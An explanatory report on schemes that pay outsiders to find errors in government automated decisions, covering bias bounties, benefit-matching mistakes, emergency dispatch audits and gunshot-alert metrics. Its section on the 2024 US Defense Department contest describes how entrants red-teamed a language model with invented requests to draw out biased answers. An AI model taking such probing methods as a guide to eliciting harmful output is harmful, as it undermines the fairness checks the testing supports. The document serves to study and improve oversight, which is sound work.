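# Paying people to find errors in government AI decisions: how to design a scheme and what the evidence shows

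## What it means to pay people to find wrong decisions

Governments use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who gets a benefit, which ambulance goes to which caller and who gets an interview for a public job. Appeals, audits and staff checks catch some of the wrong decisions. A public body can also pay people outside the normal decision process to find wrong decisions, prove they are wrong or contest them. The idea comes largely from software security, where companies offer "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws in their programs. A wrong benefit decision is harder to prove than most flaws in code, because someone first has to settle what the right decision would have been.

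In this invented example, Maria Lopes receives a housing benefit. The benefit office's software compares its records with the tax authority's, confuses her with another Maria Lopes who has the same date of birth, attributes the other woman's wages to her and stops her payment. Her letter gives "change in earnings" as the reason. Her earnings have not changed, but she assumes the office knows something she doesn't, and she does nothing until she falls behind with the rent and takes the letter to a debt adviser. The adviser has seen two similar letters that month. With Maria's consent, the adviser sends a report and Maria's payslips to a government scheme that pays people to find such errors.

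An adjudicator who works for neither the benefit office nor the adviser reviews the report. The rule counts only a claimant's own earnings, so the adjudicator asks the tax authority whose wages these were and learns that they belonged to the other woman. The report now counts as a verified error, because someone other than the reporter has confirmed it against a stated standard. The office restores the benefit and pays the missing weeks, and the scheme pays the adviser £200. If the wages had been Maria's, the adviser would have been paid nothing for her afternoon's work.

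### Four forms of scheme

The £200 depends on the outcome, which makes this an error bounty. The same mistake could have come to light under three other arrangements.

| Form | Who gets the money | What the money is for | Who bears the risk of finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bounty | Anyone the rules admit who reports an error | A confirmed error, and nothing else | The reporter |
| Paid reviewer | Someone hired to check decisions | Each case or hour of checking, whatever the result | The public body |
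| Paid tester | Someone who submits matched or invented applications | Each test carried out | The public body |
| Funded challenge | An affected person, or their adviser | The work of contesting a decision | The public body for the fee, the affected person for the time and worry |

A bounty hunter risks finding no error, and also risks finding one that somebody else has already reported. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) surveys contests that reward outsiders for finding bias in AI systems, and reproduces a classification of security programmes by the Algorithmic Justice League, a US advocacy group. Under its bounty model, organisations generally pay nothing for a flaw they already know about; under its contract model, they pay researchers regardless of findings. Twitter divided $7,000 among five winners in its 2021 contest, the first of its kind. A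 critic at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, cited in the survey, counted about 25 other participants who received nothing. Paying only the winners keeps the organiser's costs low, but it favours people who can afford to work for a week without pay.

A paid reviewer, perhaps a retired caseworker who earns a fee per file, would have found the error in Maria's case only if they had been given her file. A paid tester would not see her file, but might send the office pairs of invented claims, identical except that one claim in each pair has a very common name, and record which claims the software stops. This kind of test can reveal a fault in the system without showing that any particular claimant got the wrong decision.

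Funded challenge is closest to legal aid, because the money lets Maria's adviser take the case to a tribunal. If the adviser is paid only when the case succeeds, the adviser bears the risk again and the arrangement starts to work like a bounty. When claimants find the errors themselves, a reward may count as income and reduce the benefit at stake. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in US public benefits from two advocacy organisations, recommends paying people fairly for helping to oversee these systems and excluding that pay from eligibility tests.

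### Which decisions, and which errors

Software alone stopped Maria's benefit, but in many public services an official makes the final decision, relying on a score or a recommendation. The UK government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* covers both kinds of decision. In its workplace examples, a decision is solely automated when a system measures a worker's productivity and uses that data to set the pay for each shift. If a clock-in system flags repeated lateness and a manager then decides to issue a warning, the decision is automated but assisted. Some legal requirements differ between the two.

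Assisted decisions are harder for someone paid to find errors, because the fault may lie with the software, the official or the way the official relied on the software. An official's signature also protects less against errors than it seems to. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite experiments in which people followed bad algorithmic advice even when they had evidence that it was wrong, and one in which people followed such advice more closely when it agreed with a stereotype. Even so, assisted decisions are spreading in welfare. According to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), US states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for food assistance (SNAP) and flag possible mistakes before the benefits go out.

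The adviser's two other letters suggest that Maria's case is one of many. Restoring her payment corrects a single decision, but the matching rule stays in place and will produce the same mistake again. An error pattern is a fault that recurs across a group, and someone with authority over the system has to fix it at the source. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of software that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Front-line staff could keep correcting each result by hand, but it makes more sense to change the software.

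Patterns can also be invisible in any one file. Rotterdam used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud. Kucenko and colleagues recount that it singled out young single mothers with limited Dutch for investigation, and that some people had their benefits wrongly lowered. A mother reading her own letter could hardly have known that the algorithm had singled out a group she belonged to. Conversely, a comparison of hiring scores may show that a system marks one group down even though no individual applicant can prove that she should have got the job.

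An error can also be either a wrongful denial, which withholds something a person was entitled to, as happened to Maria, or a wrongful award, which gives a person something they were not entitled to. The same faulty match could have caused both. If the other Maria Lopes also claimed housing benefit, her wages were now missing from her record, and the office may have been paying her too much. A scheme that accepts reports of only one kind of error will miss the other, even when the same rule causes both.

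Wrongful awards and wrongful denials differ in who gains when someone finds them. When an outsider finds a wrongful award, the government can stop paying and may recover money, which can fund the reward. Correcting a wrongful denial costs the government money, and it then owes the reporter as well. Existing incentives also favour finding wrongful awards. The states now buying software to check food assistance face federal penalties for too many payment errors, which gives them reason to scrutinise what they pay out and less obvious reason to look for applicants they wrongly turned away.

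In October 2026 Donald Trump launched a Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program. Cyprus Mail's *Trump launches cash rewards for government fraud whistleblowers* (2026) reported that he promised an unlimited 1% commission on the fraud reported, while the Justice Department described awards of $10,000 to $30,000, made at its "sole discretion", for tips that lead to criminal charges. The programme pays outsiders to expose wrongdoing by people who take public money, not to find mistakes by the government's own software. A 1% commission would not work for wrongly denied benefits, because there is no payment to take a percentage of. Wrongful denials do sometimes cost the government money later, though. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban put Michigan's liability at $75 million after litigation over a faulty system for detecting fraud in unemployment insurance.

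### Base rates

How hard it is to find an error depends first on the base rate, which is the share of decisions that are wrong. If an office makes 10,000 decisions and 2% are wrong, there are 200 errors, and a reviewer who draws files at random will read 50 on average to find one. About 36% of the time, a random batch of 50 files will contain no errors, and a reviewer who wants to be 95% sure of drawing at least one needs about 150 files.

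Because errors are rare, the scheme also receives many mistaken reports. Suppose the reviewer reads all 10,000 files and has a 95% chance of judging each one correctly, which would be very good work. The reviewer catches 190 of the 200 errors, but also reports 490 of the 9,800 correct decisions as wrong. The validity rate, the share of submitted reports that become verified errors, is 190 out of 680, or 28%, and somebody has to pay an adjudicator to go through the other 490.

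The main argument for involving outsiders is that they need not search at random. Most people who bring letters to a debt adviser do so because something has gone wrong. Claimants also know things that no file contains. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban observe that where software matches records across databases, recipients are better placed than staff to spot a mismatch, because they can tell when a record is not their own. If 400 of the 10,000 decisions rested on a match by name and date of birth, and 100 of those were wrong, someone who knew to check them would find an error in one file in four, on average.

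The adviser finds errors faster but learns less about the caseload as a whole. If a bounty scheme produces 40 verified errors in a year, those may be most of the errors that exist or a small fraction of them, and nobody can tell which from the scheme's own records. To find out, a public body needs a random audit, a check of cases drawn by chance, and it has to pay for reading the correct files as well as the wrong ones.

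### Why appeals leave errors in place

If Maria had a right of appeal, why should anyone pay an adviser to do what she could have done herself? Figures for a large disability benefit give some idea of how many people use that right. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a statistical bulletin from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), follows 3.6 million initial decisions made after an assessment in England and Wales between January 2021 and December 2025. Claimants had appealed against 7% of them by March 2026. Tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they settled at a hearing, or 3% of all the initial decisions.

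Neither the 65% nor the 3% is an error rate. People who persist as far as a hearing probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 65% cannot be applied to everyone else. No tribunal looked at the 93% of decisions that nobody appealed, so the true error rate could be higher than 3%. Case managers made these decisions, so the figures are evidence about appeals, not about software.

The bulletin shows where people drop out. A claimant must ask the department to reconsider before going to a tribunal. Of the reconsiderations completed, 16% changed the award and 34% led to an appeal, so at least half ended with neither, though more appeals may still come in for the latest decisions. Some of those claimants will have accepted that the department was right and others will have given up, but the statistics cannot separate the two. Long waits probably discourage people from appealing. Benefits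 and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years* reports from tribunal statistics for July to September 2025 that the number of people waiting for an appeal on this benefit had almost quadrupled over four years.

Software adds further obstacles to challenging a decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe US applicants who do not know that an algorithm was used in the decision, and notices too vague or contradictory for the recipient to tell what to prove. Finding out more can take several trips to an office or hours on the telephone. Agencies sometimes withhold details of the system as protected intellectual property. Applicants who reach a hearing often have no lawyer, and the hearing officer may defer to the software's result or have no other criteria to decide by. This account draws on a workshop and on the experience of advocates who have fought such systems,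 so it does not measure how many people each obstacle stops. The UK government's framework asks departments to tell people in plain English when a service uses automated decisions and to give clear guidance on how to challenge one. This would remove some of these obstacles wherever departments follow it.

Because appeals are weak, a paid scheme should be judged by the additional errors it finds, meaning verified errors that appeals, audits or staff checks would not otherwise have found. If Maria would have appealed and won without help, the £200 bought her an earlier payment, which matters to a person behind with the rent, but her case would not count as an additional error.

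### How things stand

The UK framework tells departments to run "bias and safety bounties", and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also recommended bias bounties, but few have been run. Kucenko and colleagues found only five programmes, all time-limited contests organised in the United States between 2021 and 2024. One was run by a government body, the US Department of Defense. Published prize money ranged from $7,000 to $24,000 per contest. Twitter remained the only company to have run a bounty on its own AI tool, although the market research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would offer them in 2022.

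The four public programmes had entrants examine an image-cropping tool, label synthetic faces by skin tone, age and gender, probe the answers of language models, detect extremist pictures and assess where to plant trees. None of these tasks involved live decisions about claimants, callers or job applicants. The fifth programme is a private service that the security company Bugcrowd offers to firms and government agencies. The customer chooses what to test, so outsiders cannot rule out that an agency has used it on a system that makes such decisions.

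No standing government scheme is known to pay individuals for each confirmed error in live dispatch, welfare or employment decisions, but the evidence that none exists is thin. In November 2024, Kucenko and colleagues searched in English for self-described bias bounty programmes, and one researcher screened the results. They did not look for paid reviewers, paid testers or funded challenges. A few later web and news searches also found no standing scheme, but such searches could easily miss a small local scheme with another name.

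## The government bounties run so far

Twitter's 2021 contest grew out of users' complaints the year before about racial bias in the tool that cropped photographs for previews. Twitter studied the tool, withdrew part of it, and then gave outsiders the model and code and one week to find harms its staff had missed. According to Kucenko and colleagues, entrants had to explain why a harm mattered and supply code to reproduce it. Four judges scored the entries. The US Defense Department's 2024 contest also had a fixed period, a scoring scheme and a few cash prizes, but entrants did not need to write code.

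### The US Defense Department's contest

The department's Chief Digital and AI Office sought a contractor in July 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI ‘bias bounty’ programs*, the contractor would prepare the system for testing, recruit and vet the entrants, judge their submissions and suggest how to fix the biases they found. The department expected to be able to run such schemes itself by the end of the contract. The software firm ConductorAI ran the first contest with Bugcrowd.

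The US Department of Defense's first AI bias bounty opened on 29 January 2024. In its announcement, reprinted in MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), the department invited the public to take part and said they needed no coding experience, although Kucenko and colleagues note that entrants had to be based in the United States. The announcement gave 27 February as the closing date, but DefenseScoop reported that the event's website listed 11 March.

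Entrants used a chat window to test an open-source language model, with no special access to its code or documentation. They wrote requests like those a military office might make, using invented people, and pressed a "submit report" button if a reply looked biased. The rules called these requests "conceivable but notional DoD use cases", according to *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* (2024), an account by the winner, Keith Hoodlet.

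A reply counted only if it favoured or disadvantaged a group that US law protects, such as one defined by race, sex, age, pregnancy or veteran status. The contest's brief, quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, used a definition of bias taken from the law, a "disproportionate impact on a certain federally protected class". Bugcrowd's staff checked each report and gave it a priority, and ConductorAI scored it.

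The first 35 people to produce five valid findings went through to a final round, and anyone who reached five after them would have earned nothing. First place paid $9,000, second $5,000 and third $2,000, and each finalist received $250. The published total of $24,000 is exactly right if all 35 places were filled and the top three received their prizes instead of the $250. The top three would then have received $16,000 and the other 32 finalists $8,000.

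If all 35 places were filled, the contest produced at least 175 valid findings, for no more than about $137 in prize money each. The real figure was probably lower, because the finalists went on to submit more. If there were only ten qualifiers, they would have guaranteed just 50 valid findings and the prizes would have totaled $17,750, or up to $355 per finding. Neither figure includes the contractors' fees or the hours their staff spent on reports they rejected, and Hoodlet alone submitted 150 reports.

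There appears to be no published count of entrants, submissions or valid findings, so outsiders cannot calculate the validity rate. The department announced two bounties and said the second would "soon follow", but Kucenko and colleagues could find nothing about it. When the department described its earlier work in January 2025, it mentioned only one exercise with a financial bounty, in the spring of 2024, so it had probably not run a second by then.

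### What the winner found

Hoodlet asked the model to make the kinds of decisions that personnel and procurement offices make. It discriminated against pregnant women. Given a list of companies and some details about their chief executives, it regularly recommended those led by men with traditionally English names. It gave human resources work to women and software work to men, and often answered an imagined superior officer with "yes, sir!" When he asked it to pick people for a medical research project, it tended to choose young men, even though he told it to select a diverse group.

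He also made recordings to show that the results were repeatable. In one test the model chose the same three people out of five, ten times in a row. He put the probability of that happening at random at less than 0.06%, but it is actually about one in a billion, because there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Repetition only rules out random choice, however, since a model that ranked people fairly on their experience would also pick the same three every time. His other tests give better evidence of bias. In those, he kept a request constant and changed one thing at a time to see whether a change of sex or name altered the choice.

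Hoodlet and the judges disagreed about what counted as bias. The judges rejected early findings in which the model hedged, for instance by calling women "likely" to be caretakers in the home. Some of his reports were successfully reproduced, but he was then told, without explanation, that the client saw no bias. In the qualifying round he asked Bugcrowd to correct the priority of about a dozen findings that the judges had already scored, and the findings came back marked "Not Applicable". Before the final, ConductorAI changed some of the rules to steer entrants towards the findings it wanted.

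This is one entrant's account, and the judges have not published theirs. Hoodlet grants that the organisers had no earlier contest of this kind to learn from and no agreed way to classify findings, and he calls his debriefing with them productive. He also did better than anyone else under the rules he criticises, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as resentment at losing. Even with a legal definition of bias, the judges still had plenty to decide while the contest was running.

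### The medical chatbot test

The department described the results of its next exercise in a January 2025 release, *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025). More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health services, tested three language models on two possible uses: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, ran the exercise. The participants produced more than 800 "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases", an average of about four each.

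Participants were probably not paid for their findings. The release mentions no payment for this test, but it does mention the financial bounty in the earlier one. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that staff who had expressed interest "were invited to participate voluntarily". Some may have taken part during paid working hours. The release suggests that people joined out of curiosity about new technology or, as possible future patients, for a chance to improve the system.

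The department's count of 800 potential findings is more than it has disclosed about the first contest, but it has not said how many were confirmed or how many described the same fault. When DefenseScoop asked what the participants had found, the spokesperson mentioned bias "related to demographics" and shared little else. The department also kept the models' names secret during the test, to avoid prejudice, and did not give them to the press afterwards.

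The recruitment is worth copying because a clinician can tell whether a summary of a patient's notes has left out something dangerous, and most bounty hunters cannot. But the recruits were the department's own people, testing tools they might one day use, on fictional patients. Their willingness to work without prizes is weak evidence that a debt adviser would spend an unpaid afternoon on somebody else's stopped benefit.

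The department planned to turn the findings into standard test sets for judging future suppliers. It was also writing a playbook so its other branches could run similar exercises.

### Britain's advice, and contests elsewhere

The UK government recommends "bias and safety bounties" in a single line of its framework's chapter on fairness, which calls for "hackers" with an incentive to look for "discriminatory elements". The line links to a research report but includes no advice on what to pay, who should judge or whether the hackers may see real cases. The scheme is also narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only discrimination. The software that stopped Maria Lopes's benefit confused her with someone else, and her report would have qualified only if such mix-ups fell more heavily on a protected group.

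The framework dates from May 2021, the same year as Twitter's contest, when departments had almost no examples to follow. The UK government's newer *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, does not mention bounties. It recommends red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to see how it fails), independent audits, and ways for people to report errors and contest decisions. This omission does not necessarily mean the government has changed its mind, because the newer framework replaces an earlier data ethics framework, not the 2021 guidance. That guidance was still on the government's website in March 2026, with no notice of withdrawal.

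It is unclear whether any department has followed the advice. Kucenko and colleagues cite the British framework but found no British programme, though their search had limits.

The survey does include a contest with a government partner in Asia. Humane Intelligence ran it with the Indian Forest Service in 2024, offering $10,000 in prizes for work on software that recommends where to plant trees. Some entrants wrote papers on how such software could be unfair and how people might contest its recommendations. Others used a dataset to identify which features make a site suitable, or built their own recommendation system. Because the survey was English-only, it can't be used to determine how many contests governments in Europe or elsewhere in Asia have held.

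### How the designs compare

Kucenko and colleagues compare their five programmes on design choices taken from the Algorithmic Justice League's report *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* (2022). The League's researchers had studied security bounties and interviewed people who run them, including the team behind the Defense Department's "Hack the Pentagon", to see what would apply to harm done by algorithms.

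| Programme | Who could enter | What entrants worked on | Time allowed | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Anyone with an account on the bounty platform HackerOne | Twitter's own model and code | 1 week | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit, 2022 | No known restrictions | 15,000 computer-generated faces | About 6 weeks | $16,000 |
| US Defense Department, 2024 | US-based members of the public | An open-source language model, through a chat window | About 6 weeks | $24,000 |
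| Bugcrowd's private service, from 2024 | Security researchers whom Bugcrowd trusts | Whatever the customer chooses | The customer decides | Depends on the severity of the bias |
| Humane Intelligence, three contests in 2024 | Anyone for two contests, adults who signed a waiver for the other | Datasets, without the models | 6 weeks to 2 months | $9,900 to $10,000 per contest |

In all five bounties, the organiser or its customer chose the target. The League's scheme allows for adversarial bounties, which also accept reports about organisations that never agreed to be examined, but none of the five did this. A benefit claimant with a complaint about a particular system could not have submitted it to any of them.

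Another of the League's choices is whether entrants may publish their findings. Twitter and Bias Buccaneers let them do so after a set period, without asking permission. The surveyors could not establish the rule for the other three, though Hoodlet evidently felt free to write about the Defense Department's contest. The League argues that bounty platforms tend to side with the organisations under test, which pay them, on questions such as whether a report may be made public. A public body that hires a platform should therefore include the right to publish in the contract, or the results may go unpublished.

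### The criticisms and the replies

The prizes were small. SecurityWeek reported that in July 2022 the same department offered $110,000 for a one-week security bounty, which is more than four times the prize money for the six-week bias bounty. A critic at AlgorithmWatch, cited by Kucenko and colleagues, argued that Twitter's prizes were low because security flaws expose a company to losses and regulators, while the people harmed by a biased algorithm are usually not paying customers. A benefit office is in a similar position because its claimants cannot go to another provider. Kucenko and colleagues record no reply from Twitter about the money, but they do report an argument that very large rewards attract more superficial searching and more false reports.

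The winners were mostly technical people, even where the contest was open to everyone. Twitter's organisers answered a complaint about who took part by saying that entries had come from around the world and that some entrants had no background in machine learning. The Defense Department had promised that nobody needed to code, but its winner was a security professional. He partly credited his success to his education in psychology, according to SC Magazine's *Hacking AI Bias with Human Techniques*. A race to be among the first 35 also favours people who already know how bounty platforms work.

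The choice of task can change who wins. In Penn State's *Bias-a-thon*, a university contest outside the survey, the second and third prizes went to doctoral students in mass communications and sociology. One of them described to ChatGPT an engineer and a secretary being harassed by a colleague, and ChatGPT's response treated the engineer as a man and the secretary as a woman. Finding this error required recognizing a stereotype but didn't require writing code. The winners of the tree-planting contest included people trained in ecology.

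Organisers have also tended to choose targets where little was at stake for them. Twitter opened up a cropping tool it had already partly withdrawn, but not the algorithms that decided which posts and advertisements people saw. The Defense Department chose a general-purpose chatbot and tested it with invented requests. It said it did this to find unknown risks in language models, "beginning with open source chatbots". Matthew Johnson, who led the later medical work, said in the department's release that such uses were still at an early stage of "piloting and experimentation".

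That is a fair defence of testing before a system goes live, when mistakes harm nobody, but it doesn't hold once officials rely on the system. The same office already lets outsiders test live systems for security flaws. CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* announced a year-long scheme that began with its own public websites. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Launches AI Audit Challenge* invited work on systems in real use, including COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The contest was for auditing tools, so it did not pay anyone for correcting a defendant's score, but it shows that an organiser can name a system that matters.

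AI Village, a community of hackers and researchers who test AI systems, raises a further objection in *Prior Events*, which argues that both Twitter and the Defense Department held competitions and called them bounties. In a security bounty, an organisation that refuses a valid report can face consequences. The finder may appeal or go public, and Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, keeps a fund to pay researchers whom a client has wrongly turned down. A client who causes too many of these payments may be removed from the platform. The organiser of a competition awards the prizes and doesn't have to explain its decisions to the losers.

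Hoodlet's rejected findings fit that description, although the $250 for qualifying depended on confirmed findings and so worked somewhat like an error bounty for the first 35. Bugcrowd's paid service for finding bias does not remove the problem. Bugcrowd says the customer approves each finding before the researcher is paid, so the organisation with the most to lose from a finding decides whether to pay for it.

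### From invented cases to live decisions

Invented cases let a tester compare two candidates who are identical except that one is pregnant, which real files almost never allow. If the model's choice consistently depends on the pregnancy, and not on the order of the names or some other detail of the request, the tester has found a fault in that model. The office also doesn't have to release anyone's medical or financial records, and nobody loses a job during the test.

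As with any bounty, the number of findings can't be used to calculate an error rate. Entrants try requests until the system fails, and report only the failures. Nobody counted the requests that produced a fair answer, and the requests were not a representative sample of an office's work.

A fault in the test model may also disappear, or get worse, in the system an office uses. That system may run on a different model with different instructions and data, and an official may overrule its output or accept it without checking. Hoodlet's medical example gives some reason to doubt that instructions alone will remove a bias, since the model did not follow a direct request for diversity. Someone has to repeat the test on the office's system to find out whether the fault occurs there.

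Other errors can show up in invented cases only if the organiser already suspects them. The mix-up in Maria's case needed a second real person, and an invented claimant has no double in the tax authority's records unless the organiser thinks to plant one. An invented case also has no real claimant who could spot the mistake.

The judges in the Defense Department's contest had to decide only whether a reply favoured a protected group, not which of five officers deserved the training place. An adjudicator would have to answer that second, harder question to correct a live decision.

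A contest finding is therefore best used as a lead. Suppose entrants show that a recruitment tool gives lower scores to invented applicants who took a year off to have a child. The agency searches last year's real applications, finds 600 with a similar gap, and has reviewers decide them again without seeing the tool's score. If an independent adjudicator confirms that 45 of those applicants should have had an interview under the published criteria, the agency has verified 45 errors and can write to the people affected. The entrants in the Defense Department's contest could not have checked real cases this way because they had no real applications to examine.

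## Emergency dispatch: deciding which decisions were wrong

An emergency call usually leaves better evidence than a benefit decision. The dispatch centre records the call, the ambulance crew notes the patient's condition, and a hospital often makes a diagnosis within hours. With all three, an auditor can find out how ill the patient was. The auditor must judge separately whether the dispatcher made a mistake, because the dispatcher had only a few minutes and the caller's account to go on.

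### Three decisions and their errors

Software can affect the emergency response at three points. Triage software helps a call-taker rate how urgent a call is, usually from answers typed in during the call. Dispatch software recommends which unit should go, and helps decide who waits when there are more patients than ambulances. Sensor alerts can also lead police to go to a place nobody has called about. ShotSpotter, for example, uses more than 2,000 acoustic sensors in New York City to detect loud bangs. Software classifies each sound, a company employee has about a minute to confirm or change the result, and the company alerts the police if the employee thinks the sound was gunfire.

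| Decision | Error that withholds help | Error that sends too much | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| How urgent a call is | A heart attack gets a low priority (under-triage) | A sprained ankle gets lights and sirens (over-triage) | Crew's report, hospital diagnosis, death records |
| Which unit goes | The sicker of two patients waits, or a nearer ambulance stays idle | A doctor's car goes to someone who doesn't need a doctor | Vehicle positions, response times, vital signs on arrival |
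| Whether a sensor alert sends police | The system misses a shooting | Officers go to a firework | Bullet casings, video, witnesses, injured people |

A dispatch error that withholds help is a wrongful denial. Sending too much help, or over-triage, resembles a wrongful award, but it may also harm another caller, because an ambulance at a sprained ankle can't go to a cardiac arrest. Emergency services still accept some over-triage, since it is hard to judge over the telephone how ill someone is. A Norwegian study, *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, describes a certain amount as generally accepted, and cites research in which 4.8% of patients in Sweden and 4.6% in Switzerland got too low a priority. A scheme that paid for every case of over-triage would mostly pay people to report cases where the service was being cautious.

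### Judging a call by what happened next

The Swedish figure comes from comparing the dispatch centre's priority with the one the ambulance crew chose. The crew can examine the patient, but by the time they arrive, someone who was stable during the call may have collapsed. Hospital records are imperfect too, since being taken to hospital is neither an accurate nor an objective sign of a severe case, according to *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, a study from Singapore. A death doesn't necessarily mean the priority was too low. In a Swiss study, *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, dispatchers deliberately gave eight patients who died a lower priority because they believed death was certain or the patient was receiving palliative care.

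The response also changes the outcome. If a fast ambulance saves someone, the hospital record may look like that of a patient who was never in much danger.

Callers who get no ambulance have no crew report, so someone has to trace them through other records. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance* did this for 12,653 callers with suspected COVID-19. Of the 2,000 who got no ambulance, 70 died or needed organ support within 30 days. Those 70 calls are worth reviewing, but they weren't necessarily all errors, because some patients may have been fairly well when they rang and got worse a week later. Of the 10,655 who did get an ambulance, 9,320 had neither outcome, though many still needed hospital care.

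### Reviewers who replay calls

Dispatch centres commonly pay quality reviewers to listen to a sample of recorded calls and score them against the protocol, the set of questions and criteria that call-takers follow. The reviewer checks, for example, whether the call-taker asked about breathing and chose the priority the answers required. Sampling rules vary, and figures on how often two routine reviewers score the same call alike are hard to find. A protocol score can't reveal a fault in the protocol, since a call-taker who follows a bad rule will get full marks.

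Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues (2014) went further in *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, a Danish audit of whether a different decision might have saved the patient. They identified people who rang the emergency number in three regions over 18 months, received less than the highest priority and died the same day. Three consultant anaesthetists with no connection to the dispatch centres studied the recordings and medical records of 152 such patients, then met for two days to decide each case. The anaesthetists settled disagreements by discussion or, if that failed, by majority vote.

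They judged none of the deaths definitely preventable and 18 potentially preventable. In 13 of the 18, the call-taker had not used the protocol or had used it wrongly. One man who found his 77-year-old mother on the floor said she might have a broken arm and mentioned twice that she had severe trouble breathing. The call-taker recorded a possible fracture, and the mother was in cardiac arrest when the ambulance arrived.

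In the other five cases, the call-taker had responded adequately to what the caller said. In one, a man rang about his wife's breathing while she could be heard talking and yelling in the background. The nurse chose a priority that fitted the protocol, but the ambulance crew found the woman in severe respiratory distress, and she died. Anyone designing a scheme that pays for verified errors has to decide in advance whether a case like this counts. The nurse made no error if the standard is the protocol, but if the standard is what the patient turned out to need, the priority was too low and the protocol may need changing.

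The anaesthetists knew that every patient had died, and knowing this can make a warning sign seem more obvious than it was. A scheme can reduce hindsight bias by having reviewers rate the recording before they see the hospital record, and by mixing in calls that ended well.

The choice of standard may also explain why similar reviews reach different results. Andersen and colleagues found 11.8% of the deaths potentially preventable, while an earlier Finnish review they cite found 32.9%. They could not tell whether the Finnish reviewers used the same definitions. They also don't report how often their three experts disagreed before the discussion, so an auditor can't tell how much the figure of 18 depends on which experts took part.

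### Which calls to review

Suppose a centre rates 100,000 calls as low priority in a year, and 500 of them (0.5%) should have had a higher rating. Reviewers who replay a random 3,000 of those calls (3%) will find about 15 of the errors. From those 15, the centre can estimate with 95% confidence that it made between 280 and 820 errors in the year, but it will not have identified most of the patients affected.

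Suppose the centre links its calls to hospital and death records and finds 1,000 callers who, within a day, died, went into intensive care or rang back and got a higher priority. If 200 of the 500 errors are among these callers, reviewers will find an error in one of every five of their calls. The centre could use its 3,000 reviews on all 1,000 of these calls and a random 2,000 of the other 99,000. The random sample should contain about six errors, so the centre would find about 206 in total instead of 15. Its estimate of the yearly total, about 310 to 850 errors, would be almost as precise as before.

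The figure of 200 is invented, but the Danish audit suggests that the gain can be large. Andersen and colleagues found 18 potentially preventable deaths among 94,488 lower-priority callers. That is one for every 5,249 callers, but one for every eight or nine deaths they reviewed. A random 3% sample of the callers would probably have included at most one of the 18.

Linking records can also find errors that incident reports miss. *Using trigger tools to identify triage errors by ambulance dispatch nurses* (Spangler, Edmark and colleagues, 2020) studied patients in two Swedish regions whom dispatch nurses had referred to non-emergency care. It used patients' later outcomes as "triggers" to select cases for review. The review identified six avoidable harms, none of which appeared in the existing incident reports. All six patients would have received an ambulance if the nurses had strictly followed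 the decision support software.

A centre that reviews only bad outcomes will miss people who waited too long and survived. Like a bounty scheme, it also can't estimate its overall error rate. New York City's child welfare agency accepts the same limits when it reviews about 3,000 of its 50,000 yearly investigations. According to the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the agency picks the cases where software predicts the greatest risk of severe harm to a child.

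Linking works only for calls with usable records. In the Danish regions, 61% of the calls passed to the medical centres had both a valid personal number and a triage code. The dispatch centre in Bergen, Norway, deletes its recordings after three years, so *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) had no audio for 2018. Because access to the data was restricted, only one person could review the strokes that call-takers had missed. A scheme therefore needs to arrange access to confidential records, and have the recordings kept, before it hires a second reviewer.

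### Gunshot alerts in New York

The police can check a gunshot alert by going to the scene, but they often find nothing. Either nobody fired a gun, or someone fired one and left no trace. Much of the argument over ShotSpotter in New York is about how to count these cases.

In 2024, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* of the system compared alerts with police records for eight months of 2022 and 2023. The police treat an alert as a confirmed shooting if they find evidence such as a gun, casings, video, a witness or a victim, or if someone also reports the shooting to 911. In the months sampled, the police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

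In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded (caused by firecrackers, for example), and could not confirm the other 771. The share of false alerts was therefore between 5%, if every unconfirmed alert was a real shooting, and 87%, if none was. The auditors calculated that officers spent 427 hours on the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, or twice that if two officers went to each.

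The police department argued that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but it doesn't track whether this happens. ShotSpotter also told Smart Cities Dive that the audit focused on the wrong metrics. A paid reviewer could narrow the range by following up a random 100 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts, searching for casings in daylight and checking cameras and later crime reports. If ten turned out to be shootings, the best estimate for the month would rise from 122 shootings to about 199, or 21% of alerts.

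The contract scored the system by dividing the number of alerts by that number plus the number of shootings the system had missed or wrongly dismissed, and set a target of 90%. Every alert counted as a success, whether or not anyone had fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022 there were 105 alerts and 30 known misses, which gives a score of 78%. Another 165 false alarms would have raised the score to 90%. The auditors chose July 2022 as one of their eight sample months because it had the lowest contract score of that financial year, but of the eight months it had the highest share of confirmed alerts.

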